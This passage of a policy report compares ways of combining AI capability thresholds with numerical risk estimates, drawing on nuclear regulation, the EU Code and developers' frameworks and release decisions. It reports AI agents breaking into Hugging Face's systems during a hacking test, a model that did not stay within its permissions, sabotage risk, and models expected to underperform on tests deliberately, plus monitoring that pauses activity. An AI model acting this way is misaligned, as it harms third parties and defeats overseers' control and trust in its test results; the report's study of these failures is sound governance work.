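Two favourable verdicts are less reassuring when they depend on the same measurements. Suppose each test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in ten. If the errors are independent, both tests clear it one time in 100. But if eight of every ten errors happen because testers underrated the model's abilities, which misleads both tests at once, then both clear it about eight times in 100, and the second test adds very little protection.

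In the example, both verdicts depend on u. A developer might measure u = 3 on a benchmark that the model has nearly mastered, and use safeguards of 97 per cent. The model would pass the threshold easily, and its mean risk would be 0.00032. If u were really 11, the model would need safeguards of 98 per cent, and its mean risk would be about 0.0016, four times the share. Both verdicts would then be wrong, but because they agreed, nobody would see a conflict.

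Nuclear engineers deal with a related problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) tells analysts to use the same sampled value wherever the same uncertain quantity appears in their calculations. Suppose two identical valves must both fail to cause an accident, and each valve's chance of failure is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. If analysts draw the two values separately, the average chance that both fail is about 30 in a million. But identical valves have the same failure rate, so the correct average is about 50 in a million.

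A developer can make its two verdicts more independent by using different evidence for each. Its own staff could measure u with benchmarks for the threshold, while an outside group could run a trial with human participants to measure u for the risk estimate. The verdicts would conflict more often, but when they agreed, that would be stronger evidence that they were right. Both would still depend on the same assumptions about attackers unless the outside group also estimated those itself.

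### Finding the cause of a conflict

A developer can often locate the cause by recalculating the threshold with the inputs from the estimate, one at a time.

Changed access explains Case B. The threshold assumes 20 attempts with the model, and the estimate assumes 4. With 4 attempts, the requirement for a model with u = 3 falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent if the developer uses central figures, or to about 81 per cent if it uses the mean. The safeguards, at 85 per cent, meet either requirement. The remedy is to add a separate threshold for restricted access, with evidence that the vetting works, and to return to 90 per cent if the developer opens the model to everyone.

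In Case A the two tests disagree because they treat uncertainty differently. Both use the same inputs, but the threshold is based on central values and the estimate on the mean. If the developer based the threshold on the mean too, the threshold would require safeguards of 96.3 per cent, and the model would fail both tests. But the developer should first check whether it has counted a safety margin twice. If it measured u = 2 and raised the figure to 3 to be safe, an estimate centred on 3 already includes that margin. An estimate centred on 2 would have a mean of about 0.00027, and the model would pass.

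The threshold may be out of date because the threat has grown since the developer set it. If attempts doubled to 40 a year, an updated threshold would require exactly 95 per cent. The model in Case A would still pass, but its mean risk would rise to about 0.0011. The conflict between the threshold and the estimate would grow, and the developer would have a stronger reason to trust the estimate.

**A missing scenario.** An estimate can be low because analysts left out a route to harm. Suppose the estimate in Case B doesn't include theft, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the model's weights leak to all 20 groups, who could run it without filters or vetting. Including this scenario would add 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0002 to the central estimate. If that figure is as uncertain as the original estimate, the mean would rise from 0.00032 to about 0.00085, more than twice the share. A threshold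 that separately required strong protection for the weights would have addressed the risk of theft even though the estimate left it out.

**Weak elicitation.** If testers fail to draw out a model's abilities, both tests usually err in the same direction, so weak elicitation is more likely to hide a conflict than to cause one. It can cause one if the tests use different measurements, for example if one team tested the model in March and another tested it in June with better tools. The developer should compare the date, model version and tools behind each value of u, then repeat the older test.

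These checks will sometimes show that both verdicts were wrong. Finding a cause for the disagreement does not justify immediately dropping the unfavourable verdict, because a developer that looks only for faults in the test it failed will usually find some.

### The US nuclear regulator's guide

The NRC has combined engineering requirements with risk estimates for decades. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies when a plant wants to change its design or operation, for example by testing certain valves less often. The plant can support its request with a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often sequences of failures would lead to an accident. The guide is voluntary, but a plant that uses another method has to justify it. The current version appears to be Revision 3, from January 2018, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor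 Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026) still cited.

A change should satisfy five principles:

- It meets current regulations, unless the plant is explicitly asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals, which set the acceptable risk at 0.1 per cent of the other risks that the public faces.
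- The plant monitors the effects of the change.

Only the principle about small increases depends directly on the calculated risk. A plant with a tiny increase in risk must still satisfy the other four principles, so it can't use a low estimate to justify losing safety margins. NRC explains that layers of protection also guard against unforeseen failures, which neither the risk assessment nor the traditional engineering analysis can include. To show that margins are sufficient, the plant's operator must meet approved codes and the plant's existing safety criteria, or propose new criteria that leave enough room for errors in the analysis and data.

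The numerical limits apply to the frequency of damage to the reactor core and the frequency of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. A change has to satisfy the limits for both.

| Increase in core damage, per reactor-year | Increase in large early releases, per reactor-year | How the NRC responds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers the request without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk |
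| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the total is below 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for releases |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

The operator of a plant with a total core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ could therefore ask for an increase of 5 × 10⁻⁶. At a total of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the limit on added risk would be about ten times stricter. The operator could ask only for an increase below 10⁻⁶, and the NRC would expect it to look for ways to reduce the plant's risk.

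An AI regulator could use the same approach with a shared tolerance. In the example, each model may add 0.0004 while the total cyber risk from all models is below 0.004. If the total exceeded 0.004, new models might be limited to 0.00004. The regulator could then respond to a crowded market without immediately reducing the allowances of existing models, but somebody would have to estimate the total.

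The NRC compares the mean with these limits and asks plant operators to show that the result generally holds under other reasonable assumptions. The limits are deliberately approximate. The NRC examines a request more closely as its figures approach a limit, and may still approve one slightly above it if, for instance, the operator shows that part of the estimate is too pessimistic. When confidence is low, the operator can limit how widely it applies the change or introduce it in stages. For the model in Case A, that would suggest releasing it first to a few vetted customers.

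But only the NRC has this flexibility. When a plant is allowed to approve a change itself, it can't treat a figure above the limit as acceptable, though it can send the change to the NRC for review. AI companies mostly approve their own models, so the stricter practice for plants is the better comparison.

The NRC is considering wider use of numerical limits in self-approval. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a rule proposed in July 2026 would let a plant approve some changes itself if they added less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the core damage frequency and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the frequency of large early releases. The plant would also have to keep its total risk below the levels in the table and maintain adequate defence in depth and safety margins. The committee supported the approach but found little guidance on how a plant should judge whether its defence in depth and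 safety margins were adequate. An AI framework that required "adequate safeguards" without defining them would have the same gap.

### How the nuclear approach would treat the two cases

The NRC would probably reject a nuclear equivalent of Case B in its present form. In NRC (1999), its staff proposed denying requests that failed the plant's design requirements and normally approving those that met them. A plant can ask for an exemption, but it must then make its case openly.

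NRC guidance on defence in depth also covers a situation like Case B. A plant may use procedures, such as more frequent inspections, to make up for weaker equipment, but it must show that it does not rely on them too heavily, because the NRC prefers engineered protection. Vetting customers is also a procedure, and the developer would be using it to replace part of its filter. The developer could make a better case by showing that the vetting works even when determined people try to deceive the developer.

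The nuclear equivalent of Case A is a plant change that meets every requirement but still looks risky. The NRC faced one in the late 1990s, when the Callaway plant asked to repair its steam generators with electrosleeves. The request met the existing requirements but introduced new potential risks. That experience led to the NRC's *Guidance on Risk-Informed Decisionmaking in License Amendment Reviews* (2001).

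Under this guidance, NRC staff presume that a plant change which meets the rules is safe enough. They can challenge that presumption only in "special circumstances". These generally exist if the rules did not foresee the situation and the reviewer has reason to believe that the added risk would justify denying the change or attaching conditions. Reviewers then ask the plant for more information about the risk. The plant may refuse to provide it, but the NRC may then deny the change. The Risk-Informed Licensing Panel advises on such cases, and senior managers normally make the final decision to deny a change. Exceeding the numerical limits raises questions about safety but doesn't by itself show that the change is unsafe.

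According to NRC (2000), Commissioner Diaz supported the proposal but wanted staff to demand additional risk information "if, and only if" special circumstances existed. This limit protects a plant that has followed the rules from open-ended demands. AI developers could reasonably be given the same protection, since a company that meets a published threshold should be able to predict, at least roughly, what else it will have to show.

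However, the NRC also places the burden of proof on its own staff, which would be harder to justify for AI. Compliance with nuclear rules is good evidence of safety because the rules draw on decades of operating experience. AI capability thresholds have no comparable record, so in Case A the developer should have to explain why the model is safe enough despite the estimate, rather than a regulator having to prove that it isn't.

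A company that approves its own models could reasonably combine these practices. It would require a model to pass both tests and refer any exception to an outside body, named in advance, that could weigh all the evidence. The company would not release the model while the body was deciding. This would hold back some safe models, but in both cases here the developer has a fairly easy way to pass without an exception.

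### What the EU Code implies for each case

The Code doesn't specify which result prevails, so the outcome depends largely on the provider's own framework. If the framework in Case A limits the mean risk to 0.0004 as well as requiring the safeguards, the risk is unacceptable under the provider's own criteria, and the provider may not proceed. If the framework requires only the safeguards, the model meets the stated criterion, although the provider must still take the estimate into account. Leaving out the numerical limit therefore makes it easier for a provider to release the model.

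The required safety margin makes this decision harder. Samwald and colleagues also require the provider to give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including its risk estimates and safety margins. A provider that set its threshold using only central estimates would struggle to show that it had left a proper margin.

In Case B, the provider can argue that the 85 per cent figure understates the strength of its safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give both filters and limiting access to vetted users as examples of safety mitigations. If the framework counts vetting as a safeguard, the provider could have a good case for proceeding. If the framework specifically requires filters that remove 90 per cent of the increase, releasing the model would depart from it. Before release, the provider would have to add a threshold for restricted access and record how and why it had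 changed the framework.

The provider would also have to tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. In Case B, these include a sixth attempt by a group with access. The Code covers risks that will foreseeably soon become unacceptable, so a provider that planned to open the model to everyone in three months would need stronger safeguards or a different plan before the first release.

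Under the precautionary recital, providers should consider current trends in adoption and development when they identify risks. The recital does not cover how to decide whether an identified risk is acceptable. Using it to justify stopping in both cases, on the grounds that neither estimate rests on complete data, would require a broader reading, in which a provider should follow the less favourable verdict until the data improve.

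Other recitals favour flexibility. One calls for measures proportionate to the risk, and another gives credit to providers that can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means. The provider in Case B could cite the efficiency recital for its vetting, but it would have to show that the vetting achieves this, and an estimate that would no longer meet the criterion with two more attempts a year is weak evidence. The narrower reading of the precautionary recital fits its wording better, but the requirement for a safety margin gives the AI Office a firmer basis than the recital does for questioning a release in either case.

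## How developers have decided in practice

Real release decisions seldom look like Case A or Case B, because companies rarely publish both a threshold verdict and a numerical estimate for the same model. Their frameworks state what triggers stronger safeguards and who approves a release. Several decisions since 2025 show what the companies did when test results were inconclusive.

### Six frameworks compared

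Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) contains the company's own thresholds, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law and the EU Code. The other four frameworks in the table, all from 2025, are by Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing.

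| Developer | What triggers action | Does probability enter? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model reaches one of four thresholds; a Risk Report also falls due every three to six months | Staff analyse the remaining risk but need not give a figure | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability, or a new risk tier | Estimated for three of four risks, against an "acceptable" level with no figure | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
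| Google DeepMind | A Critical Capability Level | No | A corporate governance body that reviews a safety case |
| Meta | The model would help someone carry out a listed catastrophe | No | Company leadership |
| xAI | Failure rates in tests of refusal and honesty | No, only rates of behaviour | xAI, which assigns risks to named owners |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A "yellow line" (early warning) or "red line" (intolerable) | No numerical tolerance | Whichever developer adopts the framework |

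OpenAI comes closest to a hybrid framework. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, estimates the probability and severity of chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. But the framework doesn't specify what probability of 50 deaths OpenAI accepts, which anyone checking a deployment decision would need to know.

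OpenAI's testing works like the screen described in the first section. Inexpensive automated tests can rule out that a model has reached a new tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. To decide whether it has, OpenAI adds expert red-teaming and outside evaluations and then makes a "holistic judgment". It also treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

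OpenAI's framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the EU Code requires them. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers to monitor how people use a model after release. The published document is only a summary of the framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office, so outsiders can't tell whether the full version contains tiers.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each Critical Capability Level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. Meta also starts from catastrophic scenarios. Under its 2025 framework, it stops developing a model that would uniquely enable one of them, and holds back a model that would significantly help bring one about, until safeguards reduce the risk. Neither company attaches probabilities to these steps. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman,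 Rogero and Brewer) found that the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI didn't either.

The Chinese framework gives the most weight to circumstances. Its yellow and red lines depend on where people will use a model and who might misuse it, as well as what it can do. A developer that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses a red line should suspend the work. In Case B, the developer's vetting of customers would therefore count in judging whether it had crossed a line.

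xAI's framework of August 2025 has the only numerical pass marks for release among the six, but they don't measure risk. A model may answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie in fewer than half the cases in MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A chatbot that received a million dangerous questions a year and answered 4 per cent of them would pass and give out 40,000 answers. One that received 1,000 and answered 6 per cent would fail after giving out 60. The first mark is really a control indicator with no risk indicator to pair it with, because the required refusal rate stays the same however much the answers would help an attacker. xAI also gives a severity for catastrophic misuse, but nothing connects that figure to the pass marks.

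### Grading the documents

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of such documents. It grades 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, with quotations and reasons for each score. The totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining a risk tolerance, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, even a non-numerical one. Most companies also scored near zero for looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies had no role for internal auditors.

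SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score 75 per cent for governance but only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk. A company could therefore fix much of its governance by imitating its peers, but even the industry's combined practices don't yet offer a good model for setting and applying a risk tolerance.

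These grades call for some caution. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues' risk management framework, so the scores measure how far each company is from SaferAI's own ideal. A company that agrees with the Frontier Model Forum that numerical tolerances are premature will score badly on that item by design. The graders also had to use judgement, and they recorded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was.

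The greater problem is that a document may not match what a company does. A company could follow unwritten rules that are stricter, or quietly ignore the written ones. Under California's law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to remove the precise promises that SaferAI rewards. Frameworks also change, as when Anthropic replaced the top-scoring one two months after the grades came out.

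### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If it paused while companies with weaker protections continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances that depend on competitors, and a later revision clarified that it may pause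 whenever it thinks it should.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published Risk Reports. In these it analyses the risk that remains from each danger after its safeguards, assesses the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. It has also promised more than a capability threshold alone would require: to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are as dangerous.

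The new policy therefore requires more analysis of risk but sets a weaker limit on it. The old policy required risk to stay below an acceptable level, which Anthropic never specified, whereas the new one allows a larger benefit to justify a higher risk. This resembles the most flexible of the precedence rules, weighing all the evidence, and the chief executive and an officer of the company weigh it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees Anthropic's mission, receive the report after these two have approved it. The policy requires their approval only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risk from other companies' models.

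Anthropic announced that Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but its policy doesn't require a probability. The policy also no longer gives figures for severity, the other half of a risk tolerance. The 2023 version had figures for deaths and damage, but a catastrophe now means harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Anthropic's thresholds remain hard to define precisely. The one for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, and a doubled rate would mean two such years in one, or 81-fold growth. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the progress of AI systems, not the productivity of researchers. In July it addressed another ambiguous case, in which AI tools double the pace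 of research but shortages elsewhere halve it, so that progress looks normal. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, cautiously accepted the rewrite. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argued that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow, but that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. The first point is persuasive as far as it goes, because a pledge that the company expects to break misleads everyone who relies on it. But the old pledge also gave employees and critics something definite to hold Anthropic to, and the claim that "the benefits justify the risk" is much harder to disprove.

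### Six release decisions

The table lists how Anthropic and OpenAI treated six models. None of the publicly stated verdicts included a probability compared with a numerical tolerance.

| Model | Threshold verdict | Risk judgement | What governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Undecided, weapons help for people with basic training | Danger could not be ruled out | Precaution |
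| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Undecided, biological help for novices | Danger could not be ruled out | Precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | Not crossed, automated AI research | Separate report on sabotage | Threshold, supplemented by the report |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | Not crossed, novel weapons | Significant help for well-resourced groups | Threshold |
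| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Crossed, Critical for cyber | Acceptable with restrictions | Judgement about safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, autumn 2026) | Not the stated reason | Inadequate results in alignment tests | Alignment tests |

In both 2025 cases, the company applied the stronger safeguards without firm evidence that its model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has since written this practice into its Frontier Governance Framework as an example of a safety margin. The practice makes sense where the extra safeguards impose a fairly small burden, because a small chance of danger then justifies them. Hong and colleagues' trial, which used models from the same months, was too small to show whether the precaution was necessary.

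Anthropic took a precautionary approach to the threshold but still adjusted the safeguards attached to it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third-level security standard had to stop. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, and that a trick that defeats the filters was a likelier route to that than theft by one of a few employees. That may well be right, but Anthropic changed the requirement about a week before it had to meet it, so it should expect people to ask whether the deadline prompted the argument.

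Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently with Opus 4.6. It determined that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. As it had promised a few months earlier, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case about the dangers of misaligned goals, so the report was close to what the threshold required. Publishing such a report is arguably a better response to doubt than a forced yes or no, but it leaves the company to decide how much of the requirement to fulfil.

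Mythos 5 is the clearest example of how a capability threshold and a risk judgement can lead to different conclusions. Anthropic found that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, requires the model to substitute for scarce experts. With its help, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs would have to be able to design and release a new weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

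Suppose, with invented figures, that such a team has a 2 per cent chance of success and the model raises it to 6 per cent, but the team still needs its specialist. The risk from such teams has tripled, yet the threshold verdict is unchanged. An assessment against a risk tolerance would have counted the increase. The model still had safeguards, because Anthropic's policy commits it to maintaining its existing filters and access controls. Anthropic had revised the wording of this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the finding. The revision may not have changed the verdict, but Anthropic could have settled the matter by reporting the verdict under both wordings.

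### Astra and the Hugging Face incident

The decisions on OpenAI's Astra models followed a security incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

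On 7 August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, which had not taken part in the break-in, had reached the Critical level for cyber-attacks. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, but a Critical model needs them during development too, so the doubt about Astra placed a much greater burden on OpenAI than the doubts of 2025 had.

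OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many Astra workloads until they met a stricter security standard. New monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

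The monitoring has the kind of default decision that section 7 recommended for disputes. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Here, as in the 2025 cases, developers had a rule for uncertainty but none for a conflict between two verdicts.

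By 1 September OpenAI had gathered more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical, the highest danger level, which no earlier model had reached. The release began two days later, with the full cyber functions open only to a small group. In OpenAI's framework, a Critical designation determines which safeguards a model needs but does not prevent its release. The decision to release then depended on OpenAI's judgement that the restrictions reduced the risk enough.

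The cyber-attack example shows what a numerical version of that judgement would involve. Take a model with u = 11, and suppose that 2 of the 20 yearly attempts come from groups that get the full version, where monitoring removes 90 per cent of the increase. Those two add:

2 × 1/10,000 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.0002

This is half the developer's share of 0.0004. The other 18 groups use the public version, which would add 0.018 without safeguards, so its safeguards have to remove about 98.9 per cent of that increase to stay within the remaining half. If everyone had the same version, 98 per cent would be enough. Both versions count towards the same share, so looser safeguards for trusted users require tighter ones for everyone else. OpenAI has published no such calculation for Astra.

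The designation also matters under the EU Code, which requires a tier above anything the model has reached. OpenAI's top tier for cyber offence uses nearly the same words as the Critical threshold, so Astra appears to have reached it. OpenAI now has to write a fourth tier, unless the unpublished version of the framework already contains one.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, was due in October, but OpenAI held it back after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, confirmed that the model had to meet the company's safety standards before release. OpenAI based the decision on the model's propensities, whereas the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework concern capability. A stronger filter against malicious users would have done little to address the problem, which was the model's own behavior.

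The Hugging Face break-in was similar. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at most High for cyber, yet some of its agents attacked a real company. The agents were capable of the attack and inclined to carry it out, and the test environment was not secure enough. A framework that reserves its strictest internal controls for the Critical level does not cover that combination well. OpenAI conceded this when it announced that it needed an approach that goes beyond its current Preparedness Framework.

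OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by December 2026, but it has described parts of one. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. This requirement would move the main decision from release to training, where both the break-in and the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra arose. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody fully predicted.

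In late November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits for the whole industry, under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to compare across companies, which would help anyone trying to build a shared budget. But it is an even less direct measure of harm than a hacking benchmark, and developers would need a risk model to work out what a given score means for safety.

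### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer published their criticism through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extreme risks from AI, but the views are their own. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a company should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those it can't detect. They found that most frameworks tried to avoid detectable mines, some made progress on detection, and almost none allowed for the mines they would miss.

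Collman and colleagues' main evidence is the companies' wording. Companies described mitigations for models that "pose" severe risks or had "reached" a threshold, when they could only know what their tests had found. Collman and colleagues add the missing qualifiers, such as "we believe" and "we assess to". This matters because a threshold doesn't protect anyone if the test misses the capability. They expect highly capable models to underperform deliberately, in which case the tests would be least reliable for the most dangerous models.

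Collman and colleagues also object to listing risks instead of estimating the total. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no unevaluated danger posed a substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive models because they were not well enough understood. Collman and colleagues would accept leaving persuasion out if its risk were shown to be below X per cent, but not because it is poorly understood. Omissions matter more when an opponent searches for gaps. A defence that covers 99 per cent of the ways in may succeed only 1 per cent of the time if the attacker reliably finds the rest.

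Some of these criticisms are now out of date. OpenAI's framework treats test results as a lower bound, and the company says it estimates probabilities for three kinds of risk. Anthropic now analyses the total remaining risk. OpenAI is also drafting training rules, which would address another criticism, that Anthropic had standards for deployment and security but none for training. However, neither company has published how much risk it accepts, so the central criticism still applies to both.

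The best reply is that the estimates are unreliable, so a company that announced a 0.3 per cent chance of catastrophe would probably seem to know more than it does. On this view, a company expresses its uncertainty more honestly through its actions, such as treating a threshold as crossed when it is unsure, as both companies did in 2025, or stopping its training runs, as OpenAI did in 2026. GovAI's argument that a company should promise only what it will do supports the same modesty.

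Collman and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They answer that a wide range is a proper result when knowledge is poor, and that NASA publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure risk along with the level at which it would stop. In their view, estimates are published so that critics can challenge them. They also suspect that companies avoid publishing because an honest estimate of total risk would look reckless. Companies do have that incentive, but the documents can't establish that it is why they don't publish.

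The reply works well for known dangers but badly for unknown ones, because a company can't treat a threshold as crossed if nobody has written it. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring after the break-in. Mature industries expect such omissions and have a formal process for finding them. Oil companies, for example, investigate near misses partly to find and record risks they had missed, with a mitigation plan or a manager's signature for each.

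A developer could adopt that habit and roughly estimate how much risk its scenarios miss. If, to use invented figures, 2 of a company's last 8 serious incidents had followed a route missing from its scenarios, it could reserve a quarter of its tolerance for unforeseen routes. In the cyber-attack example, this would leave 0.0003 of the 0.0004 for known routes, and a model with u = 3 would need safeguards that remove 92.5 per cent of the increase instead of 90. Eight incidents are too few for a precise figure, and small incidents may be a poor guide to large ones. But the reserve would be visible, and it would grow whenever an incident followed an unlisted route.

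## Judging risk when similar capabilities are already available

The cyber-attack example compares each model with a world without AI. But when a developer is ready to release a model, customers and criminals can often get something similar elsewhere. If a criminal group can already download a model that is just as good at hacking, releasing another may give the group nothing new, and strict safeguards on it may only inconvenience honest customers. Several developers include some version of this argument in their safety frameworks.

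The argument is sound in simple cases. A chatbot that repeats the recipe for a dangerous mixture from a school textbook adds almost no risk, because the textbook is already widely available. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, consider it generally sensible to measure marginal risk, which is usually easier to measure than total risk. But the result depends heavily on the baseline, which the developer usually chooses.

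### One model, four baselines

A developer can compare its model with a world without AI, with the technology of a fixed past date, with its own previous model, or with its competitors' models. In the cyber-attack example, suppose the developer's model has u = 3 and no safeguards, and all 20 groups can use it. The models of 2023 had u = 1.2, the developer's previous model had u = 2.8, and a rival already offers a model with u = 3 and no safeguards. The developer's share is 0.0004.

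| Baseline | Yearly risk in the comparison case | Risk the new model adds | Compared with the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.002 | 0.004 | Ten times |
| Models of 2023 | 0.0024 | 0.0036 | Nine times |
| Developer's last model | 0.0056 | 0.0004 | Equal |
| Rival's model | 0.006 | 0 | Nothing |

The developer would need safeguards that remove 90 per cent of the increase if the baseline were no AI, but none if the baseline were the rival's model.

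In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whether it should include the company's own or only its competitors'. They also saw a danger in counting models that a company expects its competitors to release, because every company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Jide Alaga and Michael Chen sort baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used. They recommend that developers state the baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce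 the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest to follow because no developer controls the total risk.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a pre-AI baseline, which its analysts estimate mostly from historical rates and past cases.

### Ten releases that each pass

Suppose the developer compares each release with its last one, and each release adds exactly the permitted 0.0004. The first takes the yearly risk from 0.002 to 0.0024 and the second takes it to 0.0028. After ten releases it is:

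0.002 + 10 × 0.0004 = 0.006

Every release was within the limit, but the yearly chance of a EUR 1 billion attack has tripled, from one in 500 to about one in 167. This one developer has added 0.004 to that probability, the whole cyber tolerance that the example set for ten models. If it releases a model every three months, it reaches that total in two and a half years. Withdrawing each old model doesn't help, because its successor gives attackers everything the old one did and slightly more.

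With a pre-AI baseline, the second release would already have failed, since it would have added 0.0008.

Each of the ten steps raises u by only 0.2, which is too small for most tests to detect. The biology trial with 153 novices gave a range for u of 0.74 to 2.62. A developer that relied on a trial of that size could take steps several times larger and still believe nothing had changed. A percentage limit would make the drift worse. If each release could add 20 per cent to the existing risk, the yearly risk after ten releases would be about 0.0124, six times the starting figure.

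The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep" in its June 2025 report on how its members set thresholds. Companies with post-AI baselines can cause it together even if each releases only one model, because every release becomes part of the next company's baseline.

### What company policies allow

Williams and colleagues looked at the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

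| Developer | How rivals' models matter | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | It could lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones | Confirm this rigorously, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share evidence of that |
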